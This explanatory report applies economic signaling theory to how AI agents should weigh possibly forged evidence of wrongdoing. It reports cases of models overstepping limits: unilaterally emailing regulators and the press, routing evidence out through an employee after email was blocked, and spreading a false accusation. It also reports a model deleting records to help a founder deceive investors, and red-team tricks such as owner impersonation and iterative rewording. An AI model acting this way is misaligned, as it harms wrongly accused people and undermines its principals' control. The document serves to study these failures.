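# Costly signaling and the credibility of evidence of wrongdoing shown to AI systems

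## The decision an AI system faces when it is shown evidence of wrongdoing

Companies now use AI agents for office work. These are programs built on language models that can read files, send email and run software without a person approving each step. Some of what they read is evidence of wrongdoing, and an agent that can read it can often act on it, which gives people a reason to fake it. Signaling theory, a branch of economics, studies situations like this, in which one party knows something and another has to decide without knowing it. What the informed party says or does beforehand may or may not reveal the truth. The theory's best-known result is that an action carries information when a liar would not benefit from copying it. Economists developed this result for people and firms. Extending it to AI agents rests on argument, and experiments with AI systems so far bear on only parts of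 that extension.

Suppose an AI agent in a company's accounts department receives a dossier accusing the finance chief of fraud. An employee who found a real fraud could have sent it, but a rival who wants the finance chief suspended or a researcher testing the agent could have fabricated the same pages. How could the agent tell whether the evidence is genuine?

In this report, a genuine case is evidence of wrongdoing that really happened, presented by an honest reporter. A staged case is evidence that somebody made up or arranged to get an AI system to act. Whoever presents a staged case is a forger, even if the purpose is research. An intervention is any step the AI takes against the apparent wrongdoing, from refusing a task to contacting an authority.

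### What AI systems have done with such evidence

The behavior drew wide attention in May 2025, when Anthropic published the system card (a report on a model's testing before release) for Claude Opus 4. In one test, the model worked as an assistant at a simulated drug company, with instructions to act boldly in service of its values. When a user asked a loosely related question, the model searched the files and found a plan to hide 55 serious adverse events from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It emailed the FDA and a federal inspector general, copying a financial regulator and the news organization ProPublica, all in a single turn, before the user could step in. Anthropic said such whistleblowing might be appropriate in principle but warned that it could misfire if based on "incomplete or misleading information". The company's later constitution for its Claude models lists deception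 meant to trigger interventions as a reason for caution. After a public backlash, Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman said the behavior appeared only in test environments with unusually free access to tools and very unusual instructions, VentureBeat reported.

Other developers' models behaved in much the same way. The programmer Theo Browne built a benchmark called SnitchBench, which gives a model an email tool and incriminating documents from an invented drug company. *How often do LLMs snitch?* (Willison, 2025) describes the results and repeats part of the test. When instructed to act boldly, models contacted the government in 77.8% of runs and the media in 18.9%. Four models wrote to the government in every run, while OpenAI's o4-mini did so in just over a quarter. In Willison's own runs, o4-mini wrote only to the company's compliance and legal offices, while DeepSeek-R1 wrote to the FDA and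 two news organizations. Willison attributed the whole effect to the one paragraph of instructions urging boldness, and called the exercise play-acting. He seems right about how often models would do this unprompted, but the need for such instructions offers less protection against forgers, since someone who can plant documents may sometimes be able to plant instructions as well.

More recent tests find that external reporting is rare. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in simulated jobs. In one scenario, an AI system inside a fictional version of Anthropic finds an old folder suggesting that the company is about to publish a false safety result, and its superiors tell it to drop the matter. Across 13 models with 20 runs each, a model sent confidential material outside the company without permission in 9 of 260 runs. Claude Opus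 4.7 did so three times, six models did so once, and six never did. Twenty runs is a small sample, so a model with no such disclosures could still have a true rate of up to 16% on the interval the paper uses. The count also leaves out subtler ways of getting evidence out. In the transcript the paper examines most closely, Claude Opus 4.5 found its outgoing email blocked, gave the evidence to a hesitant junior employee, and helped her word a post to outside researchers.

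In their fraud scenario, which is closer to the work of an accounts department, a founder winding up a startup has moved $35,000 to his own account, and the records show it. In one run, GPT-5.5 helped him mislead investors and deleted the transfer from the file. In another, it refused to send the misleading notice. In a third, it warned the company's lawyer and the investors from the founder's own laptop. *Why did my model do that?* describes a similar spread in a test where a model polishing a funding pitch finds that the company's main client uses the product for surveillance. Sometimes the model adds its concerns to the email, sometimes it refuses, and sometimes it only improves the prose. These choices do not follow a consistent rule about how much evidence is enough.

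Newer models have not become uniformly harder to fool. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization for harmful actions more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. A claim of authorization differs from an accusation of wrongdoing, but someone forging evidence would benefit from the same trust.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest demonstration of an agent acting on a false accusation. In the study, twenty researchers were invited to try to break AI agents that had real email accounts, persistent memory and a shared chat server. One researcher posed as the owner of an agent named Ash and reported that a man called "Haman Harasha", after the villain of the Book of Esther, was trying to harm the owner and all Jews. She told Ash to warn everyone it could reach.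 She had only impersonated the owner and written a few lines of text, but Ash emailed its full mailing list and beyond, contacting at least 52 agents according to the study's log. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and failed only because the platform had suspended its account for an unrelated reason. Within minutes, other participants were asking about the message.

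There is very little evidence from outside the laboratory. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on October 7, almost twelve weeks later. No forger seems to have been involved, so we can learn little about staged evidence from the incident, but it shows that a false report from an AI system can reach the police.

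Nearly everything else in this record is a simulation. Researchers invented the drug company's memos, the founder's accounts and the missing safety folder, so the published rates measure how often models act on staged evidence. None of these studies compared genuine dossiers with staged ones, so they don't show whether a model can tell the two apart. The results are also harder to interpret because models sometimes write that a scenario looks like a test.

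The question will matter more as reporting by AI systems becomes accepted. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) covered two new hotlines where AI agents can report suspected misbehavior by other agents. *AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that AI systems inside companies will have access to evidence of misconduct and that developers could probably train them to report it well. It concedes that nobody has yet worked on matching the reports to the strength of the evidence.

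### The game

The accounts agent's problem becomes a signaling game once its steps stand in order.

1. Chance, which game theorists call "nature", draws a genuine or a staged case. The reporter knows which it is and the agent does not.
2. The reporter chooses a signal, meaning anything a reporter can show or do that the agent observes before it decides. The signal costs an honest reporter cG and a forger cF, counting money, effort and risk.
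3. The agent observes the signal and revises its probability that the case is genuine.
4. The agent intervenes or does nothing.

In the running example, a written dossier costs 1 to produce by hand and 0.1 with an AI system's help, whether the sender is an honest reporter or a forger. The intervention is worth BG = 10 to an honest reporter and BF = 6 to a forger. The agent's payoffs represent the good or harm its intervention does in the world, with a gain of 4 if the fraud is real and a loss of 16 if it is not. Doing nothing counts as zero, so the gain of 4 already accounts for the harm of letting a real fraud continue. The numbers are invented, and the argument depends on their relative sizes.

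| | Agent intervenes | Agent does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine case | Agent: +4. Honest reporter: 10 − cG | Agent: 0. Honest reporter: −cG |
| Staged case | Agent: −16. Forger: 6 − cF | Agent: 0. Forger: −cF |

Let p be the agent's probability that the case is genuine. Intervening yields 4p − 16(1 − p) on average, which is at least zero when p is at least 0.8. This is the action threshold t, the lowest probability at which intervening does at least as much good as harm on average. In general, if G is the gain from acting on a genuine case and L is the loss from acting on a staged one, t = L / (G + L), which depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. Here a false accusation does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, so the agent needs odds of at least four to one that the case is genuine. If the loss were also 4, t would be 0.5.

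It does not start with those odds. The prior, the share of possible reporters who have a genuine case before the agent has seen any signal, is 0.5 in the example. Acting on the prior alone would yield 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 16 = −6, so the agent needs the signal to move it. The revised probability is the posterior, and Bayes' rule gives it:

posterior = (prior × g) / (prior × g + (1 − prior) × f)

where g is the share of honest reporters who send the signal and f the share of forgers who send it. If every honest reporter sends a dossier and half the forgers do, the posterior is 0.5 / 0.75, or about 0.67, and the agent should hold back. To reach 0.8 from a prior of 0.5, the signal has to be at least four times as common among honest reporters as among forgers. A lower prior makes the demand much steeper. If one reporter in ten has a genuine case, the signal has to be 36 times as common.

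The strength of a signal as evidence therefore depends on how g compares with f, and a signal that looks impressive can be worthless as evidence. In another episode from Shapira and colleagues, a researcher emailed two agents, claimed to be their real owner, and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. The agents correctly refused to believe this, but they decided by asking the chat account, whose user replied that he was still himself. An impostor would have given the same answer, so the reply was about as likely either way and should not have changed the agents' probabilities.

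In an equilibrium, nobody would do better by changing only their own strategy, and the agent's probabilities match how reporters behave. In a separating equilibrium, honest reporters and forgers send different signals, so the agent can tell them apart. In a pooling equilibrium, both behave alike, so the posterior stays at the prior of 0.5 and the agent leaves the finance chief alone whether or not there is a fraud. In partial pooling, some forgers copy the honest signal and others don't, so the signal raises the agent's probability of fraud without making the agent certain.

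Cheap talk means messages that cost the sender nothing, whether true or false. It can still be informative when the sender and receiver want the same thing, but a forger wants the agent to intervene when it should not. A dossier that costs 0.1 to write and could bring a payoff of 6 is very nearly cheap talk.

### Malicious forgers and evaluators

The rival who wants the finance chief gone and the evaluator who wants to test the agent both present staged cases, but their incentives are very different.

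The rival gains only if the agent intervenes, and risks dismissal or prosecution if somebody traces the dossier back to them. That risk is part of cF. The rival may find it easy to plant a file or imitate a colleague, but if the agent asks the company's bank to confirm a transfer, the rival usually can't forge the bank's reply.

An evaluator can fabricate evidence of wrongdoing to test an AI system. For its September 2026 system card, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions per model from about 2,100 scenario descriptions. In these sessions, an AI investigator can set the tested model's instructions, play the user, invent tools and their results, and rewind the conversation to try another approach. Some sessions include copies of Anthropic's internal code. Evaluation can also be very cheap. Willison put the cost of running all of SnitchBench at around $10. An evaluator working with permission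 also doesn't risk prosecution.

An agent that rarely intervenes will discourage a rival from forging evidence, but it won't deter an evaluator who only wants to know what the model does, because that evaluator learns something either way. Some critics doubt that evaluators are so neutral. Maury Shenk, who runs the AI alignment company Ordinary Wisdom, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) that researchers can set up such scenarios to reach a particular outcome, and that Anthropic seems to have an incentive to present language models as dangerous. Lynch and colleagues say that they searched for interesting failures and revised their scenarios against particular models. An evaluator who does that has a stake in whether the model intervenes, and keeps improving the forged evidence until it does.

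An intervention inside a sealed test harms no real finance chief, so if half of all staged cases were such tests, the average loss from acting on a staged case would fall from 16 to 8, and t would fall to 8/12, or about 0.67. An agent that calculated this way would act more readily the larger the share of staged cases it believed were tests, and its behavior in tests would no longer predict its behavior at work. Claude's constitution, in a passage that Lynch and colleagues quote, asks for consistent behavior "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". The running example follows that approach and counts the full loss of 16 for every staged case.

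### What the game leaves out

The game leaves out honest reporters who are mistaken. An employee who misreads an ordinary consulting fee as embezzlement has neither a genuine case nor a staged one, but will send as costly a signal as someone who has found a real theft. Costly signals can show that a reporter is sincere, but not that the reporter is right. Suppose that signals separated sincere reporters from forgers perfectly, but that one sincere reporter in four had misread the accounts. The probability of real wrongdoing would then be 0.75, which is still below the threshold if a mistaken accusation does as much harm as a forged one.

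Often there is no visible reporter. In the drug company test, the model came across the files while working, and the "signal" was whatever somebody had left in a folder. The signaling game still applies if a forger might have planted the files, but the agent has nobody to question.

The choice between intervening and doing nothing is also too simple, because an agent can intervene in several ways. Writing to the compliance office, as o4-mini did, risks less than writing to a regulator, and each step has its own gain, loss and threshold. The threshold is a standard for judging what an agent does. It does not describe how current models decide, since GPT-5.5 responded to one founder in three different ways.

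Finally, the game is played only once, but real forgers can try again. In another *Agents of Chaos* case, a researcher got Ash to adopt rules kept in an online document that the researcher could edit. He then added instructions, including a list of people to ban from the chat server on invented charges. Ash refused to act on the document roughly half the time. After each refusal, the researcher reworded the instructions, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given, and in the end Ash complied every time.

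## The cost condition that separates honest reporters from forgers

Suppose the accounts agent intervenes against the finance chief when it receives a certain signal and does nothing otherwise. An honest reporter who sends the signal ends up with BG − cG, and one who stays silent ends up with zero, so honest reporters will send it as long as cG is no more than BG. A forger does the same sum with different numbers and stays out as long as cF is at least BF. The signal separates them when both conditions hold:

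cG ≤ BG and cF ≥ BF

The usual convention is to break ties in favor of separation, so a forger who would only break even doesn't send the signal. Every honest reporter then sends it and no forger does. The agent assigns fraud a probability of 1 when the signal arrives and 0 when it doesn't, so the agent is right to follow its rule. Nobody has a reason to change strategy, so this is a separating equilibrium.

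A dossier written by hand fails the cost condition. It costs honest reporters and forgers the same amount, 1, so a forger who uses it to obtain an intervention worth 6 makes a net gain of 5.

Neither condition depends on the prior, so if a signal fully separates honest reporters from forgers, the agent can trust it even when only one reporter in ten has a genuine case. But with that prior of 0.1, if just 5% of forgers copy the signal, the posterior falls to about 0.69, below the agent's threshold of 0.8.

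### Spence's job market

The idea comes from labor economics. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) considers an employer who cannot tell how productive applicants will be. In its main example, some workers produce 1 for the employer and others produce 2. An amount y of education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2, counting time and mental strain as well as money. Education does not affect productivity. The employer believes that anyone with at least y* of education produces 2, and pays those people 2 and everyone else 1.

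Being taken for a productive worker is therefore worth 1 to any applicant. Less productive applicants won't get the education if y* is more than 1, and productive applicants will if y*/2 is less than 1. Any requirement y* between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly, and the employer's belief is correct.

In the fraud case, the agent corresponds to the employer, honest reporters to the productive workers, forgers to the less productive ones, and the intervention to the higher wage. In Spence's example, both groups stand to gain the same amount, so education can separate them only because it costs the productive workers less. Honest reporters and forgers usually also differ in what they stand to gain, so the condition above needs both BG and BF.

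Spence had in mind people who apply for jobs too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, so employers have to rely on the cost of the signal instead. Most people who report wrongdoing also do so too rarely to build a reputation. The analogy is weaker for those who receive the signal. Spence's employer hires repeatedly, finds out how productive each worker is, and corrects any mistaken beliefs. An AI agent that sends a dossier to a regulator may never learn whether the fraud was real. If it wrongly believes that some signal is too costly for forgers, the mistake could last a long time.

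### How much documentation to ask for

In Spence's example the employer can raise or lower the requirement, and the accounts agent can similarly ask for more documentation. Let one unit of documentation be one suspicious payment traced from the invoice through the approval to the bank statement. Each unit costs an honest employee with access to the files 0.5. It costs a forger 2, because the forger has to invent the documents and keep them consistent with all the others.

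If the agent asks for n units, the forger stays out when 2n is at least 6, which means n is at least 3. The honest reporter takes part when 0.5n is at most 10, which means n is at most 20. Any requirement from 3 to 20 units therefore separates them. Three units cost the honest reporter 1.5 and leave a net gain of 8.5.

Economists call this smallest sufficient requirement the least-cost separating signal. In the model, asking for more is wasteful because, as Spence put it, further increases "improve the quality of the sorting not one bit." Rasmusen (2005), in *Signalling*, describes a job market where any education level from 7/8 to 77/32 separates able workers from less able ones. The lowest level is best because it saves the able workers money without making anyone else worse off.

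How much the honest reporter has to pay depends on how cheaply the forger can work. With the honest reporter's unit cost fixed at 0.5, the requirement grows as forgery gets cheaper:

| Forger's cost per unit | Units needed to keep the forger out | Cost to the honest reporter | Honest reporter's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 15 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
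| 0.2 | 30 | 15 | −5 |

At 0.3 the honest reporter only breaks even. Below that, keeping the forger out takes more documentation than an honest reporter would find worth providing, so separation fails. The fraud is as real in the bottom row as in the top one, and the files are as easy for the honest reporter to copy, but the reporter can no longer prove the fraud this way.

A real agent would not know which row applied. To be safe, it could ask for 10 units where 3 would be enough. At a forging cost of 2 per unit, this would also deter forgers with stakes as high as 20. The extra 7 units would cost the honest reporter 3.5.

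The calculation also assumes that the agent can ask for any number of units. Suppose it can ask only for a summary worth 2 units or a full audit worth 25. The summary costs the forger 4, less than the prize of 6, and the audit costs the honest reporter 12.5, more than the prize of 10. Neither request separates the honest reporter from the forger, although forging costs four times as much as honest work. Spence made the same point with education available only in amounts of one or three units, and concluded that a cost advantage for the productive is "necessary but not sufficient" for signaling.

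### Cost relative to stakes

The "necessary" half of that conclusion depends on Spence's assumption that honest reporters and forgers have equal stakes. In the table's third row, forging a unit costs 0.4 and documenting it honestly costs 0.5, yet requiring 15 units still separates the two groups because honest reporters care more about the outcome.

Dividing each cost by the matching stake gives the general rule. The forger stays out when cF/BF is at least 1, and the honest reporter takes part when cG/BG is at most 1, so a separating signal must satisfy

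cF/BF ≥ cG/BG

The signal's cost must be at least as large a share of the forger's prize as of the honest reporter's. This condition is necessary for separation but not always sufficient. The handwritten dossier meets it, costing the forger a sixth of the prize and the honest reporter a tenth, but forgers still send it because their prize is worth much more than the cost. If reporters can increase the effort in small steps and both costs grow in proportion, the condition is sufficient, because the agent can raise the requirement until the forger's cost equals the whole prize.

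A signal can separate honest reporters from forgers even if it costs everyone the same. *When It Pays to Be Truthful*, a textbook chapter on signaling games, gives the example of fishers caught in bad weather. Help is worth 1 to those in distress, who will lose everything without it. Others are strong enough to get home alone with an expected payoff of u, which help would raise to v. Calling for help costs every fisher the same amount. If that cost is between v − u and 1, only the fishers in distress will call, provided the other boats care enough about them to come. By the same logic, an agent in the running example could demand any pure expense between 6 and 10, and only honest reporters would pay it.

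The running example gives honest reporters a larger stake than forgers, which makes the condition easier to meet. In practice, an employee who reports a fraud may gain little beyond seeing it stopped, while a rival who forges evidence could gain the finance chief's job, and a trader who has bet against the company's shares could make a fortune. Suppose the honest reporter's stake is 3 and the forger's is 30. For documentation to separate the two, forging a unit of it has to cost at least ten times as much as producing it honestly.

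This is also why a large cost advantage isn't always enough. With unit costs of 0.5 and 2, the honest reporter will supply at most 20 units, which would cost a forger 40. The signal fails if the forger has more than 40 at stake. The same failure occurs in Rasmusen's job market, where workers get either one unit of education or none. At first, able workers produce 5.5 and education costs them about 1.5, while the others produce 2 and it costs them 4. Education separates the two groups. Rasmusen then raises the able workers' output to 12, which lowers their cost of education to about 0.7, a sixth of the others' cost. But education no longer separates the groups, because the less able workers' cost is still 4, and they can now gain more than that by passing as able, where before they would have gained less.

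No document is therefore convincing in itself. The same bank statements could separate honest reporters from forgers in a dispute over an expense claim but not during a takeover battle, when somebody might pay a great deal to have the finance chief removed. An agent deciding how much evidence to ask for would need some idea of who gains from the intervention, and how much.

The inequality cF ≥ BF assumes that a forger profits only if the agent intervenes. The cost condition is therefore a defense against people who want the intervention, and it doesn't fit evaluators well because they benefit from the test itself. A signal would deter an evaluator only if it cost more than the test was worth, and simulated evidence is so easy to produce that it is hard to think of a purely digital signal that would cost that much.

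### Why an honest signal can be free

The condition sets a minimum on the forger's cost but only a maximum on the honest reporter's, so it can hold even when honest reporting costs nothing. This is easy to overlook because people often summarize the theory as saying that signals are believable when they are costly. Biologists argued for decades over whether that summary is correct.

The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that a peacock's tail is a reliable sign of quality because only a healthy bird can bear the burden. He called this the handicap principle, and later argued that the waste itself makes the display believable. Many biologists doubted the principle until Grafen (1990) published a mathematical model in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*. In the model, males differ in a quality that females can't see. Each male chooses how much to advertise, and females infer his quality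 from the advertising. Grafen showed that honest advertising is stable if the marginal cost of advertising, divided by the marginal benefit of a better impression, is lower for better males. This condition is close to the ratio form above. He drew a much stronger conclusion from the model, that persuasive signaling always involves waste because "only costs enforce honesty."

*Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) showed that the stronger conclusion is wrong. Its simplest counterexample is an imaginary signal that costs nothing up to the animal's true quality and is lethal above it. Every animal then signals its true quality at no cost. The paper also constructs smooth cost functions that behave almost the same way, including one for a version of Grafen's game in which honest males incur a cost of less than 0.01. The cost of moving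 away from the truth keeps the signals honest. In the running example, a forger would incur a cost of 6 or more, so nobody forges in equilibrium.

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) later gave a more general proof in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*. They took the function that gives the cost of each possible signal and expanded it around the honest outcome. The first term is the cost to an honest sender, the second cancels the benefit of a slight exaggeration, and the third makes honesty the sender's best choice rather than the worst. Where costs and benefits simply add up, as in the accounts example, the conditions for stable honesty restrict only the second and third terms. The first can be zero or even negative, meaning that the sender would benefit from sending the signal even if nobody responded. Grafen got a positive cost because he also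 assumed that the worst males incur no cost and that costs rise with the strength of the signal, so every better male must incur some cost.

Economists accepted this more easily. Rasmusen remarks in passing that education can separate workers even if it costs the able ones nothing, or if they enjoy it. Biologists still argue about it, partly over terminology. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, want to drop the term "costly signalling" along with the handicap principle, and complain that other researchers still treat the two as the same. In their account, a signal can be honest because lying costs dishonest senders more or because it benefits them less, as with the fishers. In a paper with Grafen, Biernaskie (2018) treats handicaps and effectively free signals as products of one theory. Both camps now accept that honest signals can be almost free, so the remaining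 dispute matters little to someone designing an AI agent.

An agent that trusts a dossier because it obviously took months to compile makes the same error as Zahavi. The months of work are evidence only if a forger would not have done that much work for what the forgery could gain. A single page that an honest employee copied in two minutes can be much better evidence if a forger would have had to break into a bank to get it.

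*Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication* models bacteria that give off a basic signal as a by-product of cooperating, at no extra cost, while "liars" incur a cost to produce the same signal. In the simulations, liars survived only where the costs of signaling and responding were both very low, and even there they were rare. An honest reporter can be in the cooperators' position when the evidence is something ordinary work has already produced, such as the reconciliation sheets an accounts clerk fills in every month.

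Forgers who are deterred never incur cF, so nobody can measure it by studying honest reports. Biologists have the same difficulty with baby birds, whose begging is supposed to signal hunger to their parents. *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* notes that the costs might become visible only if researchers could make chicks beg more than their hunger justifies, and chicks that have eaten enough won't do so voluntarily. Forgery is easier to study, because a developer who wanted to know whether a kind of evidence would separate honest reporters from forgers could pay skilled people to forge it and record what they spent.

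Lachmann and colleagues also expect cheap signals where the receiver can check the claim or both sides want the same thing, and costly signals elsewhere, particularly in one-time encounters. They compare the peacock with the male sparrow, whose black throat patch shows how well he fights. The patch takes almost no resources to grow, but other sparrows can test it by coming closer or starting a fight, and they attack birds that exaggerate. A peahen can't test a male's genetic quality this way because it shows up only later, in the offspring. An AI agent that can look up a disputed payment in the company's own ledger is more like the sparrows testing a rival, while one that has only an anonymous dossier about an unrecorded conversation is more like the peahen.

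They also warn that signals that depend on the cost of production could lose their value, because natural selection favors animals that find less costly ways to send the same signal. Forgers have a similar incentive to find savings, and each saving moves the agent down a row in the table. Costs that the receiver imposes are safer, because the signaling animals don't control them.

### When lying itself has a price

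So far, the cost of a signal has meant the cost of producing it. But many written reports cost about the same to produce whether they are true or false, and the difference between honest reporters and forgers is the cost of lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models this cost, and links cheap talk, where lying is free, to models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie.

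In Kartik's model, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, and the sender wants the receiver to think it is higher than it is. In a report of wrongdoing, that number could be the severity of a fraud. In the simplest version, a sender who knows that the severity is x and reports m bears a cost of k × (m − x)², where k measures how costly lying is. With k = 8 and a true severity of 0.5, reporting 0.7 costs 0.32 and reporting 1 costs 2, so bigger lies cost disproportionately more. If k is zero, the report is cheap talk. As k grows very large, reports come close to the truth.

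Kartik names several sources of such costs. Someone may check the facts later and punish a false report, falsifying accounts takes time and money, and experiments suggest that many people dislike lying. A rival inside the company could face all of these costs. An evaluator with permission faces no punishment and probably feels little guilt, so k is close to zero.

The accounts example fits this model if we treat a staged case as a fraud of severity 0 that the forger reports as severity 1. The forger then bears a lying cost of k in addition to the cost of writing. With a handwritten dossier, a k of 5 raises the forger's total cost to 6, which deters the forger, while the honest reporter's cost is still only 1. Lying costs can therefore produce the low-cost honest signals that Grafen thought impossible.

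In Kartik's full model, almost everyone exaggerates between the two extremes. The receiver expects this and discounts every claim, so a sender who told the exact truth would seem to be reporting something milder. Honest people therefore have to exaggerate too, and bear the penalty for it, to be understood correctly. The receiver can still infer the true severity behind moderate claims, because each level of severity leads to its own level of exaggeration. At the top of the scale there is no room left to exaggerate, so a range of serious cases all produce the same extreme claims and the receiver can't tell them apart. This happens however large k is, but it doesn't appear in the simple game, which has only genuine and staged cases.

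If people who report to AI agents behave like the senders in Kartik's model, the most serious accusations will be the least informative about how serious the wrongdoing is. That would be a problem because those accusations are the most likely to prompt drastic intervention. However, the model was built to study exaggeration, so its sender always has some true level to report. Outright fabrication is a more extreme case.

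### Honest reporters who cannot afford the signal

In the table of documentation costs, every honest reporter had the same unit cost of 0.5, but real reporters' costs vary a great deal. A senior accountant can trace a payment in an afternoon, while a warehouse worker who has noticed that deliveries don't match the invoices may have no access to the bank statements, no money for a lawyer and no free time during working hours. Spence's broad definition of cost covers all of these obstacles, as well as fear of retaliation.

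Suppose forging a unit costs 0.6, so the agent must ask for 10 units, and half of all honest reporters have a unit cost of 1.2 instead of 0.5. Ten units would cost these reporters 12, more than the 10 they would gain, so they don't report. The signal remains perfectly reliable, since every dossier that arrives is genuine. But the agent now acts on only half of the real frauds, and its average gain per possible reporter falls from 2 to 1.

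Lowering the requirement to 8 units would let the poorer reporters meet it, at a cost of 9.6. But forgers would meet it too, because it would cost them only 4.8. So no single requirement admits every honest reporter and keeps every forger out.

If the agent asks less of people who have less, such as warehouse workers, forgers can take advantage of the lower requirement. An agent reading email sees only a claim to be a warehouse worker, and a forger who would rather supply 8 units than 10 will make the same claim. The lower requirement would be safe if being a warehouse worker were what Spence called an index, a characteristic such as age that people can't change, rather than a signal, which they can.

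Requirements could also differ between groups for no good reason. In another of Spence's examples, men and women are equally productive and face the same costs of education, but the employer expects 1.1 units of education from productive men and 1.9 from productive women. Both expectations are self-confirming. Productive women get 1.9 units because less won't convince the employer, who then sees that women with 1.9 units are productive. An AI agent could likewise come to demand far more proof from contractors, say, than from permanent staff, even if contractors were no less honest.

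An agent that asks for too much documentation might not learn from experience that it is doing so. Spence points out that when an employer's beliefs drive a group out of the market, the employer gets no new data about that group and has no reason to revise those beliefs. Likewise, the agent never hears from the honest reporters who could have shown that its requirement was too high.

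## What happens when a forger can copy the signal

A handwritten dossier costs 1 no matter who writes it. That is too little to deter forgers, so the dossier can't support a separating equilibrium. The outcome then depends mainly on whether the prior is above or below the agent's action threshold of 0.8.

If the prior is 0.9 and every possible reporter sends a dossier, the posterior is still 0.9, and the agent does best to act on all of them. Honest reporters then make a net gain of 9 and forgers 5, so nobody has a reason to stay silent. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which the agent learns nothing from the dossiers. The agent gains an average of 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 2 per possible reporter, although one in ten of the finance chiefs it acts against is innocent.

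With the running example's prior of 0.5, an agent that acted on a dossier everyone sends would lose 6 on average. It would therefore ignore the dossier, so nobody would spend 1 on one. This is another pooling equilibrium, in which reporters stay silent and every real fraud continues. If a dossier did arrive, Bayes' rule would not determine the agent's belief, because nobody sends dossiers in this equilibrium. An agent that assumed the sender was a typical potential reporter would put the probability of fraud at 0.5 and do nothing, so silence would still be everyone's best choice.

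### Partial pooling

With the same numbers, dossiers can also have some effect. Suppose all honest reporters and a share f of forgers send one. The posterior is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5f). When f is small, the agent acts on every dossier, which attracts more forgers. When f is large, the agent ignores every dossier, and forgers stop sending them. These effects balance when the posterior is exactly 0.8, which requires f = 0.25.

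At that point the agent does equally well by acting and by ignoring, so it can act on some dossiers and ignore the rest. Forgers must be indifferent too, or they would all send dossiers or all stay out. A forger pays 1 for a chance r of gaining 6, and breaks even when r is 1/6. In general:

f = (prior × (1 − t)) / ((1 − prior) × t)

r = cF / BF

Agents could act on 1 dossier in 6 overall without choosing at random. The agents at one company in six could act on every dossier while the rest ignored them all, as long as forgers couldn't tell which agents were which.

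Biologists call this a hybrid equilibrium. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) describes it with a chick that may be needy or healthy and a parent deciding whether to feed it. The equilibrium exists when the parent wants to feed only needy chicks, when healthy chicks lose too little by begging to be deterred, and when a parent that did not know the chick's condition would keep the food. The dossier meets the equivalent conditions. Wagner's *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling* finds the same response rate in Spence's job market, where passing as a productive worker is worth 1. If education costs the less productive workers an amount below 1, employers reward it with a probability equal to that cost.

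### What cheaper writing changes

The forgers' share f depends only on the prior and the agent's threshold, while the agent's response rate r depends only on the forger's cost and stake. A lower cost therefore changes r but not f. The table shows what happens when AI help cuts the cost of a dossier from 1 to 0.1 for everybody, given 2,400 possible reporters, half of whom have a genuine case.

| | Written by hand | Written with AI help |
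|---|---|---|
| Genuine dossiers sent | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Forged dossiers sent | 300 | 300 |
| Share of dossiers the agent acts on | 1 in 6 | 1 in 60 |
| Real frauds acted on | 200 | 20 |
| False accusations acted on | 50 | 5 |
| Agent's total gain | 0 | 0 |
| Honest reporter's average net gain | 0.67 | 0.07 |

After AI writing tools arrive, the agent acts on 20 real frauds instead of 200. Forgeries make up a fifth of the dossiers in both columns, so someone who audited only the agent's inbox might conclude that the tools had done no harm. If the agent had kept acting on 1 dossier in 6, a forger could have spent 0.1 to get an average return of 1, and every forger would have sent a dossier. The agent has to respond less often until forgery stops being profitable, and it can't do that without neglecting genuine dossiers too. Each honest reporter saves 0.9 on writing but ends up worse off, because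 the agent is less likely to act on the report.

The share of forgeries stays constant because the agent's choice is all-or-nothing. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models job applicants whose employer can give any assessment between low and high. In its partial pooling case, all the able applicants and some of the weaker ones submit the same application. The employer's probability that such an applicant is able must equal the cost of imitation divided by the benefit of being taken for able. Suppose half of all applicants are able. If imitation costs 80% of that benefit, a quarter of the weaker applicants imitate. If it costs 60%, two thirds do. Here, a lower cost of imitation does lead to more imitators, and the employer thinks less of everyone who submits that application. An accounts agent that could scale its intervention to its confidence would be in a similar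 position to the employer.

The zeros in the table mean that the agent does no better than if it had ignored every dossier. When dossiers are handwritten, for example, it gains 200 × 4 = 800 from the real frauds and loses 50 × 16 = 800 on the false accusations. Each dossier is still informative, since it raises the probability of fraud from 0.5 to 0.8. But forgers keep the probability at 0.8, where the average gain from acting is zero. If a signal fully separated honest reporters from forgers, the agent would gain 4,800 from the same 2,400 people.

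The agent could do better if it could commit to a response rate in advance. If a developer fixed the rate just below 1 in 6, no forger would profit, every dossier would be genuine, and the agent would gain almost 800. But an agent that knew every dossier was genuine would have reason to act on all of them, and forgers would return as soon as it did. A trained model might stick to a fixed rate more reliably than a person would, but this is conjecture. With AI-written dossiers, the rate would have to be below 1 in 60, and the gain would be less than 80.

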